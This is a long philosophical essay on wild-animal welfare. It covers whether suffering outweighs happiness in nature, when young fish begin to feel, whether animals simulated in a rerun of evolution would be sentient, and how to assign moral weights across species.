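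These are good objections to the Evening Out Argument, though most of them are as speculative as the argument itself. In the comments, Jim Buhler defended a pessimistic theoretical argument that selection favours suffering because punishment often motivates better than reward. Gloor replied that animals learn to avoid punishments and seek out rewards, so they may end up with more rewards than punishments. Another commenter, Abraham Rowe, said that scientists who study wild-animal welfare seem to put little weight on theoretical arguments like these and to think welfare depends on the details of each species.

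Groff, too, has agreed that such arguments deserve relatively little weight. The better evidence should come from how animals actually live and die.

### The dispute over net welfare

Horta argues that suffering vastly outweighs happiness among wild animals. Most animals die soon after they come into existence, usually by starving or being eaten, with little time to enjoy anything. He accepts that many of them may not be sentient and that their suffering is brief, but thinks they outnumber the survivors by so much that neither point matters much.

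To show this he works through the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He takes a population of a million adults, each laying two million eggs, for a total of two trillion. He then assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance that young cod are sentient, and that each suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering from one breeding season is 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years. (Only females lay eggs, so the figure should be about half this.)

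That is a great deal of suffering, but the example doesn't show that it outweighs the happiness. Over a year, the million adults live a total of one million years. Adjusting for the same one-in-ten chance of sentience leaves 100,000 years, about 16 times the total duration of the young's suffering. If adult cod have mildly pleasant lives, their happiness could outweigh that suffering, unless ten seconds of dying is far more intense than ten seconds of ordinary adult life.

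In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik says he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. He infers that most animals, except perhaps those that live longer than about three years, experience more suffering than happiness. By his estimate, even a good life of a few months doesn't outweigh the pain of the death that ends it. But this estimate is one person's guess about a kind of death he hasn't experienced, and other people might give up only a week of life to avoid it.

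*Most animals have bad lives*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even simple animals such as fish act as if they are in intense pain shortly before they die. This behaviour is evidence about a netted or wounded adult fish, but much weaker evidence about a larva a few millimetres long that is eaten by a jellyfish.

By contrast, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit try in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) to debunk, at least partly, the "hellish" picture of nature that they think has replaced the idyllic one. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, they argue that many predators kill fairly quickly and that the body's shock response may numb an injured animal's pain, which helps it escape. They mainly call for better ways to measure welfare in the wild, and they offer the positive picture as an alternative to an untested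 assumption.

Lists of hardships prove little, because a list of everything unpleasant that happens to a healthy person in a year would also look grim. The shock response is a good reason to doubt that being caught by a predator always hurts as much as it appears to, but it gives less reason to doubt the suffering caused by starvation or parasites, which kill slowly.

Neither side has much data on what life is like at different ages. Hecht, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, proposes to organise the question around what he calls welfare expectancy, the total welfare that a newborn animal can expect over its life:

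W₀ = Σ dₓwₓ

Here dₓ is the chance of dying at age x, and wₓ is the total welfare, good minus bad, in a life that ends at that age. The sum covers every possible age at death. An average lifespan can't replace this calculation. A life expectancy of three years could mean that every animal lives for three years, or that two-thirds die at one and the rest live to seven. The second population will have a very different mix of experiences from the first.

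The formula allows for a short life to be a good one. A bear cub with a good mother may have a pleasant first year and face its worst period only after she leaves it to feed itself. Its life might be worth living if it dies at eleven months, but might not be if it dies during the hungry months after she leaves.

Hecht compared life expectancy with maximum lifespan in 152 populations of fish, birds, mammals and reptiles. Most animals reached only 10% to 30% of the greatest age known for their species. This supports Horta's complaint that people tend to picture healthy adults when they think of wild animals. The figures also understate early death in the most prolific species, because the life expectancy of a fish that lays a million eggs would be far below 10% of the maximum if it were measured from the egg.

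Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, cite Hecht's paper to support the view that suffering predominates in many wild animals' lives. Hecht's paper is better evidence that most lives are short than that suffering predominates in them. It treats the absolute level of welfare as too uncertain to rely on and recommends comparing ages within a species. To find out whether W₀ is above or below zero, somebody still has to supply values for wₓ, and nobody knows whether the youngest animals have any welfare to measure.

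### When a young fish begins to feel

A newly fertilised egg is a single cell with no nervous system and, on almost any view, feels nothing if eaten. If adult fish can feel, they begin to do so at some point in their development. For the fish with a million eggs, when this happens matters more than anything in the dispute over shock responses or evolutionary budgets.

To estimate how much more, suppose a fifth of the remaining young die every day. After about two months, only two of the million are left. If those two then live for ten years each, they live 20 animal-years in total, where an animal-year is one animal alive for one year. The next table shows how much time the young spend alive after they begin to feel.

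| Feeling begins | Young still alive | Time they live after that |
|---|---|---|
| When the eggs are laid | 1,000,000 | 13,700 animal-years |
| Day 2 | 640,000 | 8,800 animal-years |
| Day 18 | 18,000 | 250 animal-years |
| Day 30 | 1,200 | 17 animal-years |
| Day 59 | 2 | Almost none |

Real death rates vary widely and aren't constant, so only the pattern matters. If young fish can feel within days of the eggs being laid, those that die young have nearly all the experience in the population. If feeling starts after a month, the two survivors together spend about as much time able to feel as all the others combined.

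Hatching time makes some difference. A cod's eggs take two or three weeks to hatch in cold water. If a fifth died each day, about 98% would be dead by day 18, many before they had anything that could be called a brain. Zebrafish eggs hatch after two or three days, so at the same death rate more than half the brood would still be alive at hatching. Horta recognises that many animals die before they are developed enough to be sentient. His one-in-ten figures for cod allow for this but don't come from studies of larvae.

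The evidence on larvae comes mostly from zebrafish, since laboratories keep them in large numbers. A five-day-old larva has about 100,000 neurons and can already hunt. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues found that larvae of this age swim less in weak acid, and that adding painkillers to the water reduces the effect. So very young fish have some of the biological mechanisms involved in pain. This doesn't show that they feel it, because a nervous system can detect damage and change behaviour without any experience, as when a person with a severed spinal cord pulls back a foot.

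Even if larvae can feel, it is unclear how good or bad most of their short lives are. A larva that lives comfortably off its yolk and then dies instantly may suffer very little, while one that uses up its yolk, finds no food and takes days to starve could have a thoroughly bad life. Fisheries biologists can estimate the share of larvae that meet each fate, and those estimates would be more useful for judging net welfare than another evolutionary model.

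If newborn fish can suffer, and many of them starve, then Horta is very probably right about prolific fish, because no plausible amount of enjoyment in two adults could make up for that suffering. If newborn fish can't suffer, the balance depends on the lives of juveniles and adults, where Browning and Veit's doubts are substantial. Nobody yet knows whether larvae can suffer, so nobody has good grounds for confidence about the balance of suffering and enjoyment in nature as a whole.

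Nematodes are the most numerous animals in Cotra's census. A *C. elegans* worm can fertilise its own eggs and lays about 300, so in a stable population roughly 299 of them die without breeding. It is far from clear that an adult worm can feel anything, but if it can, a newborn probably can too, because the worm hatches with 222 of its eventual 302 neurons.

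## Whether simulated animals would feel anything

Nobody knows whether a newly hatched fish or worm can feel, and simulating one adds a second puzzle, because nobody knows whether a computer program can feel either. The argument that simulated animals would feel goes as follows:

1. The biological animals are sentient.
2. Their sentience depends on what their nervous systems compute.
3. A rerun of evolution performs the same computation.
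4. So the simulated animals are sentient.

Sceptics of the conclusion reject different steps of the argument for it. The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that fish feel no pain. Anil Seth, also a neuroscientist, doubts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that computation is enough for consciousness. A programmer who represents each animal as a dot with an energy score can accept that real animals feel but deny that the dots do.

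### Evidence that the original animals feel

Researchers can't observe an animal's feelings, so they look for behaviour and brain activity that accompany feeling in people. The evidence is strongest for mammals and birds. In a 2020 study, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal with their heads whether they had seen a faint light. Activity in one high-level brain region matched what the crow reported, even when the crow was wrong about the light.

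The evidence for fish is weaker but still substantial. When Lynne Sneddon let zebrafish choose between a bare compartment and one with plants and gravel, they preferred the second. After she injected them with acid, they moved to the bare compartment if its water contained a painkiller. Brian Key objects that human pain depends on the layered cortex, which fish lack. But crows solve complex problems without a layered cortex, so other brain tissue can apparently perform at least some of its functions.

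Some insect responses to harm also go beyond reflex. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice of feeders, some heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but used them more often when the cooler feeders were less sweet. They chose by colours they had learned earlier, so the choice was more than a reflex on touching something hot. In a 2024 study, Gibbons and colleagues touched bees on one antenna with a hot probe, and the bees groomed that antenna more than the other.

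Older observations suggest the opposite. Craig Eisemann and colleagues pointed out in 1984 that insects with crushed feet keep putting their full weight on them, and that a locust may go on feeding while a mantis eats it. Perhaps insects feel some injuries and not others. Damage signals may also guide a bee's choices without hurting.

There is much less evidence about nematodes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* how *C. elegans* learns to avoid chemicals and temperatures it has met alongside something harmful. Kotaro Kimura and colleagues reported in 2023 that worms given a few seconds of electric stimulation kept fleeing for a minute or two afterwards and ignored food on the way, which looks a little like fear. But a hungry worm that finds no food speeds up and wanders, while a hungry bee flies back to where it fed before. Andrew Barron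 and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects, unlike nematodes, have a unified picture of themselves in their surroundings, and that this is enough for experience.

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to guide precautions. Birch also helped organise the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024. Its signatories find strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, they see "at least a realistic possibility" of it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). The declaration doesn't mention nematodes.

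A critic writing in The Transmitter called the declaration a broad overstatement that could harm research. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objected instead that animals obviously have sensations, and that the signatories made this seem uncertain only by using a confused concept of consciousness.

Birch uses a realistic possibility of sentience to justify precautions, and it may be enough for that. The argument about simulated animals requires more, because it starts from the claim that the original animals are sentient. That claim is very likely true of crows and probably true of fish. It is an open question for insects, and there is little reason to believe it of nematodes.

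### When feeling began

A rerun that starts with worms might not contain feeling at first. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg date the origin of consciousness by looking for an ability they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of sights, smells or actions predicts something good or bad, and can then build further learning on that. Vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives can do this. Jablonka and Ginsburg therefore place the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian period, when these groups first appear in the fossil record.

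Michel Cabanac proposed a later date. He found that handling a mammal, bird or lizard makes its heart race and its temperature rise, and that frogs and fish don't react this way. He concluded that emotion began with the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. But in 2015, Sonia Rey and colleagues found that stressed zebrafish raise their temperature by swimming to warmer water, which weakens his case for excluding fish. Nicholas Humphrey limits sentience further, to warm-blooded animals.

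At the other extreme, the biochemist Nick Lane suggests that even bacteria have a physical basis for feeling, in the electrical potentials across their membranes.

| Who | What marks the start of feeling | Rough date | Share of a 600-million-year run with feeling animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Electrical potentials across cell membranes | Before nervous systems | All |
| Jablonka and Ginsburg | Open-ended learning by association | 540 million years ago | 90% |
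| Cabanac | Racing heart and raised temperature when handled | 320 million years ago | About half |
| Humphrey | Warm blood | 200 million years ago | A third |

The last column assumes that the run follows Earth's timetable and that simulated animals can feel. Lane's proposal, which gives the earliest date on the list, makes the second assumption doubtful, because feeling would depend on real electrical fields and a program only represents those fields with numbers.

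### Whether the right computation is enough

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Chalmers developed the best-known argument for it in detail. In a version about a fish, a surgeon replaces the fish's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The fish goes on feeding and fleeing as before. It would be odd if its feelings vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or faded while its behaviour stayed the same, so the fish probably still feels once its whole brain is silicon.

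Ned Block replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. If feeling depends on living tissue, the feelings would fade during the operation, however odd that sounds. Rosa Cao doubts that anyone could make the silicon parts. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, which makes it hard to separate the signalling from the chemistry.

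Cao's objection is strong against the surgeon but weaker against a rerun, because a programmer doesn't have to fit anything into a living brain and, with enough computing power, can simulate nitric oxide as well as voltages. Her examples are good reasons to want a more detailed simulation, but they don't show that no simulation could be detailed enough.

John Searle thought that making a simulation more detailed would not make it feel anything. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program can't by itself produce understanding, and he took the same view of other mental states. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could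 memorise the rulebook and still not know any Chinese.

Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and Seth makes the same comparison: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really adds. Both examples are correct, but neither shows whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Saying that the rain would feel wet to a simulated fish doesn't help, because it assumes the fish can feel.

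Seth also thinks that brains work by predicting their sensory inputs, and that this ability evolved mainly to keep the body alive, for instance by controlling heart rate and temperature. Emotions, in his view, are how this regulation feels from the inside. The cells that do the predicting also have to keep themselves alive, and they constantly rebuild their own parts. He argues that a brain therefore has no clean division between software and hardware, and he suspects that only living things can be conscious. He calls his case "not watertight" and accepts that it may be entirely wrong.

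Simulated animals would be more lifelike than any chatbot, with bodies to maintain and food to find. If Seth is right, that probably isn't enough for them to feel anything. He thinks metabolism, like digestion, needs real materials, and a simulated worm only models the burning of fuel.

His critics say the features he lists don't separate conscious things from unconscious ones. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects several of their replies. Matthias Michel points out that sponges and yeast regulate themselves too, and that people under general anaesthetic keep digesting and breathing. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain itself in the relevant sense. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties may not be unique to living systems.

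These are good objections to the claim that consciousness requires life, but they don't show that computation is enough for consciousness. Only about a third of the philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted functionalism, which is a broader view than computational functionalism. But rejecting computational functionalism doesn't rule out conscious machines, because some other theories also allow them.

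Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a physical system's cause-and-effect structure, particularly how much the whole does that its parts would not do separately. What matters in a computer is how its physical parts affect each other, not which program it runs. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a simple computer simulating a small network and found that it reproduced the network's behaviour but not its cause-and-effect structure. Under this theory, a fish simulated on an ordinary processor would have no experience of its own, though it might have some on a machine with a physical circuit for every neuron, connected as in the fish.

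Scott Aaronson worked out in 2014 that the theory implies a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted this, but many others take it as a reason to reject the theory.

High confidence in any of these views would be unreasonable. Computational functionalism has the advantage of explaining why changing what a brain is made of should make no difference if everything it does stays the same. But every creature known to be conscious is alive and has a nervous system made of cells, so we can't tell from observing them which of these facts matters.

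### How much of an animal a program copies

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. In their terms, a simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Most writers on rerunning evolution call both "simulation", which obscures a large difference in how likely the animals are to feel anything.

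Four different programs could make a simulated worm back away from a hot patch of soil. The simplest uses a single rule, which reverses the worm whenever the temperature goes above a threshold. A slightly better one uses a small artificial network tuned by selection. A third has one simple unit for every neuron in a real worm, and a fourth divides each neuron into segments and calculates the electrical currents in all of them. If computation can produce feeling, the fourth worm is the most likely to feel something, because it copies the most of what happens in a real worm and nobody knows which part matters for feeling.

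All the estimates of 10^41 FLOP or more are based on the computation needed per neuron or synapse. A population of worms that each followed a single rule would need only a tiny fraction of that. So the reruns that need the most computation are also the most likely to contain feeling, and someone who expects a rerun to need little computation has much less reason to worry about it. The match is imperfect, though, because 10^41 FLOP would only be enough for rather crude neurons. Cotra's figure allows about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron.

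#### Worms

Existing simulations of animals fall well short of emulation, even for *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists first mapped in 1986. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons send signals to the body but don't yet receive any back. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, simulates signals in both directions and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes such work as imperfect and limited to a narrow range of behaviours.

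A wiring map isn't enough to predict how signals travel through the worm's nervous system. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths predicted from the wiring, because chemicals also carry messages outside the synapses. Cao had this kind of difficulty in mind, and it arises even in an animal with only about 300 neurons.

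#### Flies

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how a much more publicised simulation works. In the company's video, a virtual fruit fly follows taste cues towards some banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats. Its brain has about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program updates the brain with what the body senses and steers the body using the activity of a few outgoing neurons, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. Separate controllers, trained by the virtual body's developers to imitate real flies, determine the leg movements.

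The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. This matters for sentience because a fly that eats without being hungry lacks the state that might feel bad. The company is open about these limits, but it had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

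Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that a network based on a nematode's wiring could also drive a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If a network based on a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, a lifelike walk is very poor evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain.

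#### Mice

The most detailed large simulation has no behaviour. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and the United States used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the ions and voltages in each, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. But it simulates the cortex at rest, without a body. It also leaves out the parts of the brain below the cortex, which control hunger and carry pain signals from the body.

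The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor guide to whether it would feel anything. Bradley and Saad cite a supercomputer model of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, that ran about 600 times slower than a real one. The cerebellum contains most of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one are conscious.

The mouse model has detailed neurons but produces no behavior. The fly model does behave, but its neurons are crude and it has hardly any internal states. The worm model comes closest to a complete animal, but real nematodes may not feel anything. There is therefore little reason to think that any of the three feels. Still, nothing obvious prevents someone from eventually combining a body, internal states and detailed neurons in one simulated animal.

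#### Animals with no original

Unlike all these projects, a rerun would not copy real animals, so researchers could not compare its creatures with biological originals as they can compare a virtual fly with a real one. Saying that a rerun performs "the same computation" could then mean only that it uses the same sort of neurons, shaped by selection in similar ways. We would have to judge whether these animals feel anything by what they do and how their brains work, roughly as we would judge fish from another planet.

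Judging whether simulated animals feel anything would be easier in one respect than judging whether a chatbot does. Chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so their claims to suffer are very weak evidence. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Animals in a rerun of evolution would not have learned from human writing. If a simulated crab guarded an injured claw and gave up food to avoid the place where it was hurt, imitation of people could not explain its behavior.

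### Whether selection needs pain that is felt

Even so, the crab might behave like this without feeling anything. Selection depends on what animals do, so a variant that avoids injury leaves more offspring whether its damage signals hurt or are merely numbers that change its behaviour. For decades, game characters have run away when their health scores get low.

Simple learning doesn't need felt pain either. James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats so that no signals from the hind legs could reach the brain, then shocked one hind leg whenever it hung down. The severed part of the cord learned to keep the leg raised. Unless a piece of spinal cord can suffer by itself, the rats learned to avoid harm without feeling pain.

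Other kinds of learning may need awareness. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. People learned to blink at the tone without noticing the connection when the tone and puff overlapped, but when there was a gap of about a second, only those who noticed the connection learned. Other psychologists have disputed this result. If it holds up, it is some evidence for experience in fruit flies and bees, which can also learn across such gaps.

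The behaviour of octopuses in Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment is harder to explain as a reflex. She let each octopus choose between two chambers, then injected some with acid while they were in the one they preferred. Those animals later avoided that chamber. When she gave them a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses injected with only salt water showed neither change. The acid seems to have put the animals in a lasting bad state, and they seem to have valued relief from it.

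Ng argues that feelings guide flexible behaviour. An octopus might weigh an injury against a meal by how bad or good each one feels. But a sceptic can reply that the octopus could compare them equally well using numbers, without feeling anything. Ng's argument shows that flexible animals need something with the effects of pain, but not that they need to feel it.

Whether pain differs from a signal that plays the same role depends on computational functionalism. Suppose a signal seizes and holds an animal's attention, lowers its mood for hours and teaches it what to avoid. Functionalists would say that a signal that does everything pain does is pain, and that selection for flexible behaviour would therefore also produce pain. If functionalism is false, selection inside a computer could produce the same behaviour without any feeling.

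Both sides can agree that selection won't produce anything as elaborate as pain where a reflex would do. A simulated sea floor with one kind of food and one kind of danger might never favour more than reflexes. A program could also be conscious without having anything like pleasure or pain, a possibility Arbital raises about the components of an AI. Such beings would not suffer, though some people would still object to creating and deleting them in great numbers.

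### Putting probabilities on it

The argument needs all its premises, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, someone might think it 80% likely that fish are sentient, 50% likely that this sentience depends on computation, and 70% likely that a detailed rerun would copy the right computation. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance that the simulated fish feel anything. If the same person thought it only 5% likely that nematodes are sentient, the chance for simulated nematodes would be slightly under 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, and other theories of consciousness could raise the results. But someone who takes the argument seriously could easily conclude that simulated fish probably don't feel anything, while still giving a substantial chance that they do.

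Few philosophers have published their own numbers. One who has is Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*. Provided that technological progress doesn't stop in the next century, he thinks it about 60% likely that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives the following chances:

- about 40% that people run them on a large scale without believing that the minds are conscious
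- about 60% that people run them on a large scale intentionally
- about 25% that nobody runs them on a large scale

These add up to more than 100% because the first two can both happen. Together they imply a 75% chance of large-scale use once it is feasible, or 45% overall.

These are one philosopher's judgements about social simulations, which Saad defines as modelling at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. He expects people to run such simulations for research, entertainment or profit. A rerun of evolution would contain vastly more animals and have far less commercial use. His rule of thumb is that simulations needing more computation are less likely to happen, so the chance of a rerun with sentient animals should be much lower than 45%. His 60% also covers brain-like hardware and designs that nobody has thought of yet, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary computers alone.

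His 40% estimate for unwitting use may carry over to animals better than his other estimates. People in a social simulation could say that they were conscious, even if nobody believed them. Researchers rerunning animal evolution would get no such reports, and might not know at what point in the run the animals had begun to feel.

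## How much suffering one rerun could contain

The total depends on how many animals a rerun simulates, how likely they are to feel anything, and how good or bad their lives are. One formula combines these:

W = R × Σ (N × Y × p × m × w)

W is the expected total welfare, and a negative W means that suffering outweighs enjoyment. R is the number of runs, which could be one or a million depending on how much luck intelligence requires. Σ is a sum over groups of animals, such as fish or insects. For each group:

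- N is the number of animals alive at a typical moment.
- Y is the number of years the group exists.
- p is the probability that its members are sentient.
- m is their moral weight, the value of their best or worst possible year compared with a human's.
- w is their average net welfare per year, from −1 (as bad as their lives can be) to +1 (as good as they can be).

One unit of W is worth as much as one year of human life in full health. Y is the number of simulated years, so a program that finishes in a century still contains 600 million years of animal life. The totals below are for a single run.

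### Animal-years

The number of animal-years is N × Y. The populations of nematodes, insects and sea arthropods come from the earlier cost estimates and the 2018 census. Reducing Suffering puts the number of fish at 10^13 to 10^15 or more, and bristlemouths, a group of small deep-sea fish, may alone number 10^14 to 10^15. The table uses the census figure of 10^15 fish.

Land vertebrates are harder to count. Tomasik estimates 100 to 400 billion birds and up to a trillion mammals, but his ranges for reptiles and amphibians each run from 10^11 to 10^14. One field study found about 10,000 reptiles per square kilometre on the floor of an Indian rainforest, while another found 3.5 million per square kilometre in Puerto Rico. The table uses 10^13 for all land vertebrates together.

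| Animals | Alive at once | Years | Animal-years | Total for this row and those below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 600 million | 6 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Sea arthropods | 10^20 | 500 million | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Insects | 10^19 | 400 million | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 500 million | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Land vertebrates | 10^13 | 370 million | 4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^21 |

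Leaving out nematodes reduces the total about twelvefold. Leaving out sea arthropods, most of them tiny crustaceans, reduces it by about the same factor again. Leaving out insects as well reduces it 8,000-fold, or more than 400,000-fold if there are only 10^13 fish. For someone who already doubts that nematodes and crustaceans feel, the count therefore depends heavily on whether insects do.

### Births and lifespans

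The number of animal-years doesn't depend on how long each animal lives. Ten fish that live for one year each add up to ten animal-years, the same as one fish that lives for ten years. The table assumes that populations were always about as large as they are now.

The number of deaths depends heavily on lifespans. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas assume that a tenth of all wild animals die each year, which implies an average lifespan of ten years. With 10^13 vertebrates alive at any time over 500 million years, that makes 5 × 10^20 deaths. They call this assumption very conservative, and it is, since most young fish die within weeks. With 10^15 fish alive at any time and one death per fish per year, the total is a thousand times higher. Kahane writes that quadrillions, perhaps quintillions, of sentient beings suffered during evolution,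 and that there may have been more. If fish are sentient, a quadrillion (10^15) such beings could be alive at once.

Ten deaths per worm-year would give 6 × 10^30 nematode deaths. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The low end of his range can't include bacteria, because more than 10^30 of them are alive now.

The count of animal-years may also be too low if a census of fish misses newly hatched larvae. In the earlier example of a fish that lays a million eggs, the offspring that die young live a total of 8,800 animal-years after their second day, while the two survivors live a total of 20. If larvae can feel at that age and the census leaves them out, the true total for such a species would be more than 400 times the census count.

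### Moral weights

A moral weight is a conversion rate between the welfare of different species. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, produced the best-known estimates in a 2021–2022 project. The project estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states its members can experience. If a human's welfare can run from −50 to +50 and a chicken's from −5 to +5, the chicken's range is a tenth of the human's.

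Rethink assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. Its researchers then took the following steps:

1. They considered what pleasure and pain might be for, such as learning or choosing between options.
2. They listed over 90 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's feelings can be.
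3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of these traits in 11 farmed species.
4. They combined the results from several models, and adjusted them for the probability that each species is sentience-capable at all.

They also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, based partly on how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to the animal. This is one reason the top of the range for shrimp is above the human level.

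The next table gives some of the results, on a scale where a human is 1. The means come from *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical report on the same project with almost identical medians. The neuron counts also come from Rethink.

| Animal | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Neurons compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.869 | 1/390 |
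| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.568 | 1/6,600 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.19 | 1.149 | 1/1.1 million |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.196 | 1/250,000 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 1/100,000 |

These weights already include the probability of sentience, so they replace p × m in the formula. Multiplying them by p again would count the same doubt twice. Because the weights are for biological animals, applying them to a simulation still requires multiplying by the chance that a computer copy would feel what the original feels.

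The formula requires means because W is an expected value. The mean weight for shrimp is six times the median because of a small chance that shrimp feel about as intensely as people. Dismissing that chance would make the weight much lower.

The weights compare how intense feelings can be at a given moment. The value of a whole life also depends on how long it lasts, which Y already covers, so the weights don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. The size of a range also doesn't show how bad the worst state is. A range of ten points could run from −5 to +5 or from −9 to +1, and an animal with the second range could suffer almost twice as intensely as one with the first.

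Rethink calls its estimates placeholders, and the website for the project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". One reason to doubt them is that the method may be unable to give any organism a very low weight. Vasco Grilo points out in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025) that one of Rethink's models counts 37 traits equally. In that model, a sentient organism with a one-in-eight chance of having just one of those traits would get a weight of at least 0.003. Grilo extended the method to nematodes and got a weight of at least 0.0033, even after allowing for a 93% chance that they feel nothing.

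Bob Fischer, who led the project, replied that the method was never meant for organisms whose chance of sentience is extremely low, and that people should rely only on the orders of magnitude. This reasonably defends using the weights for chickens and carp. But Rethink's work leaves the formula without a moral weight for nematodes, which make up more than 90% of the animal-years in a rerun.

### Counting heads or counting neurons

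The simplest option is to give every sentient animal a weight of 1, but this exaggerates a worm's suffering if its worst experience is far milder than a person's. Tarsney and Thomas note that lower weights for simpler animals seem to conflict with impartiality, and that a principle that discounts animals may also discount some humans. However, impartiality only requires giving equal welfare equal importance, so it allows lower weights for animals whose experiences are milder.

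A head count also requires deciding what counts as one animal. Reducing Suffering estimates that the world has 10^15 to 10^18 coral polyps. Each is a tiny animal with its own mouth, but many grow joined in a colony, so a reef could count as one creature or as millions.

Head counts are also sensitive to small probabilities. Rethink's mean probability that *C. elegans* is sentient is 6.8%, and its median is 0.4%. The mean gives an expected 4 × 10^28 sentient nematode-years per rerun, close to the total animal-years for sea arthropods, while the median gives about 2 × 10^27.

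The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed weighting animals' interests by how many neurons the animals have, according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*. A beetle with 50,000 neurons would then count for very little. Neuron counts are at least measurable, and they roughly match most people's intuitions about which animals matter more.

Adam Shriver argues against relying on neuron counts in Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*. Extra neurons may make an animal more intelligent without making its pain worse, and we don't discount the pain of young children because they do badly on intelligence tests. Intelligence might also reduce suffering, since a person can find some comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end. The evidence from brain scans is mixed. In some studies, people with a thicker cortex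 in one region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies linked more pain to less brain volume.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that elephants have 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans. Weighting suffering by neuron count would therefore make an elephant's broken leg matter three times as much as a person's. Counting only neurons in the cortex avoids this, because most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, but it would give no weight to fish and insects, which have no cortex like a mammal's.

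Shriver concludes that neuron count should be one factor among several, which seems right. A brain needs some minimum number of neurons to represent an injury and respond flexibly to it. Beyond that minimum, nobody has shown that ten times as many neurons make pain ten times as bad.

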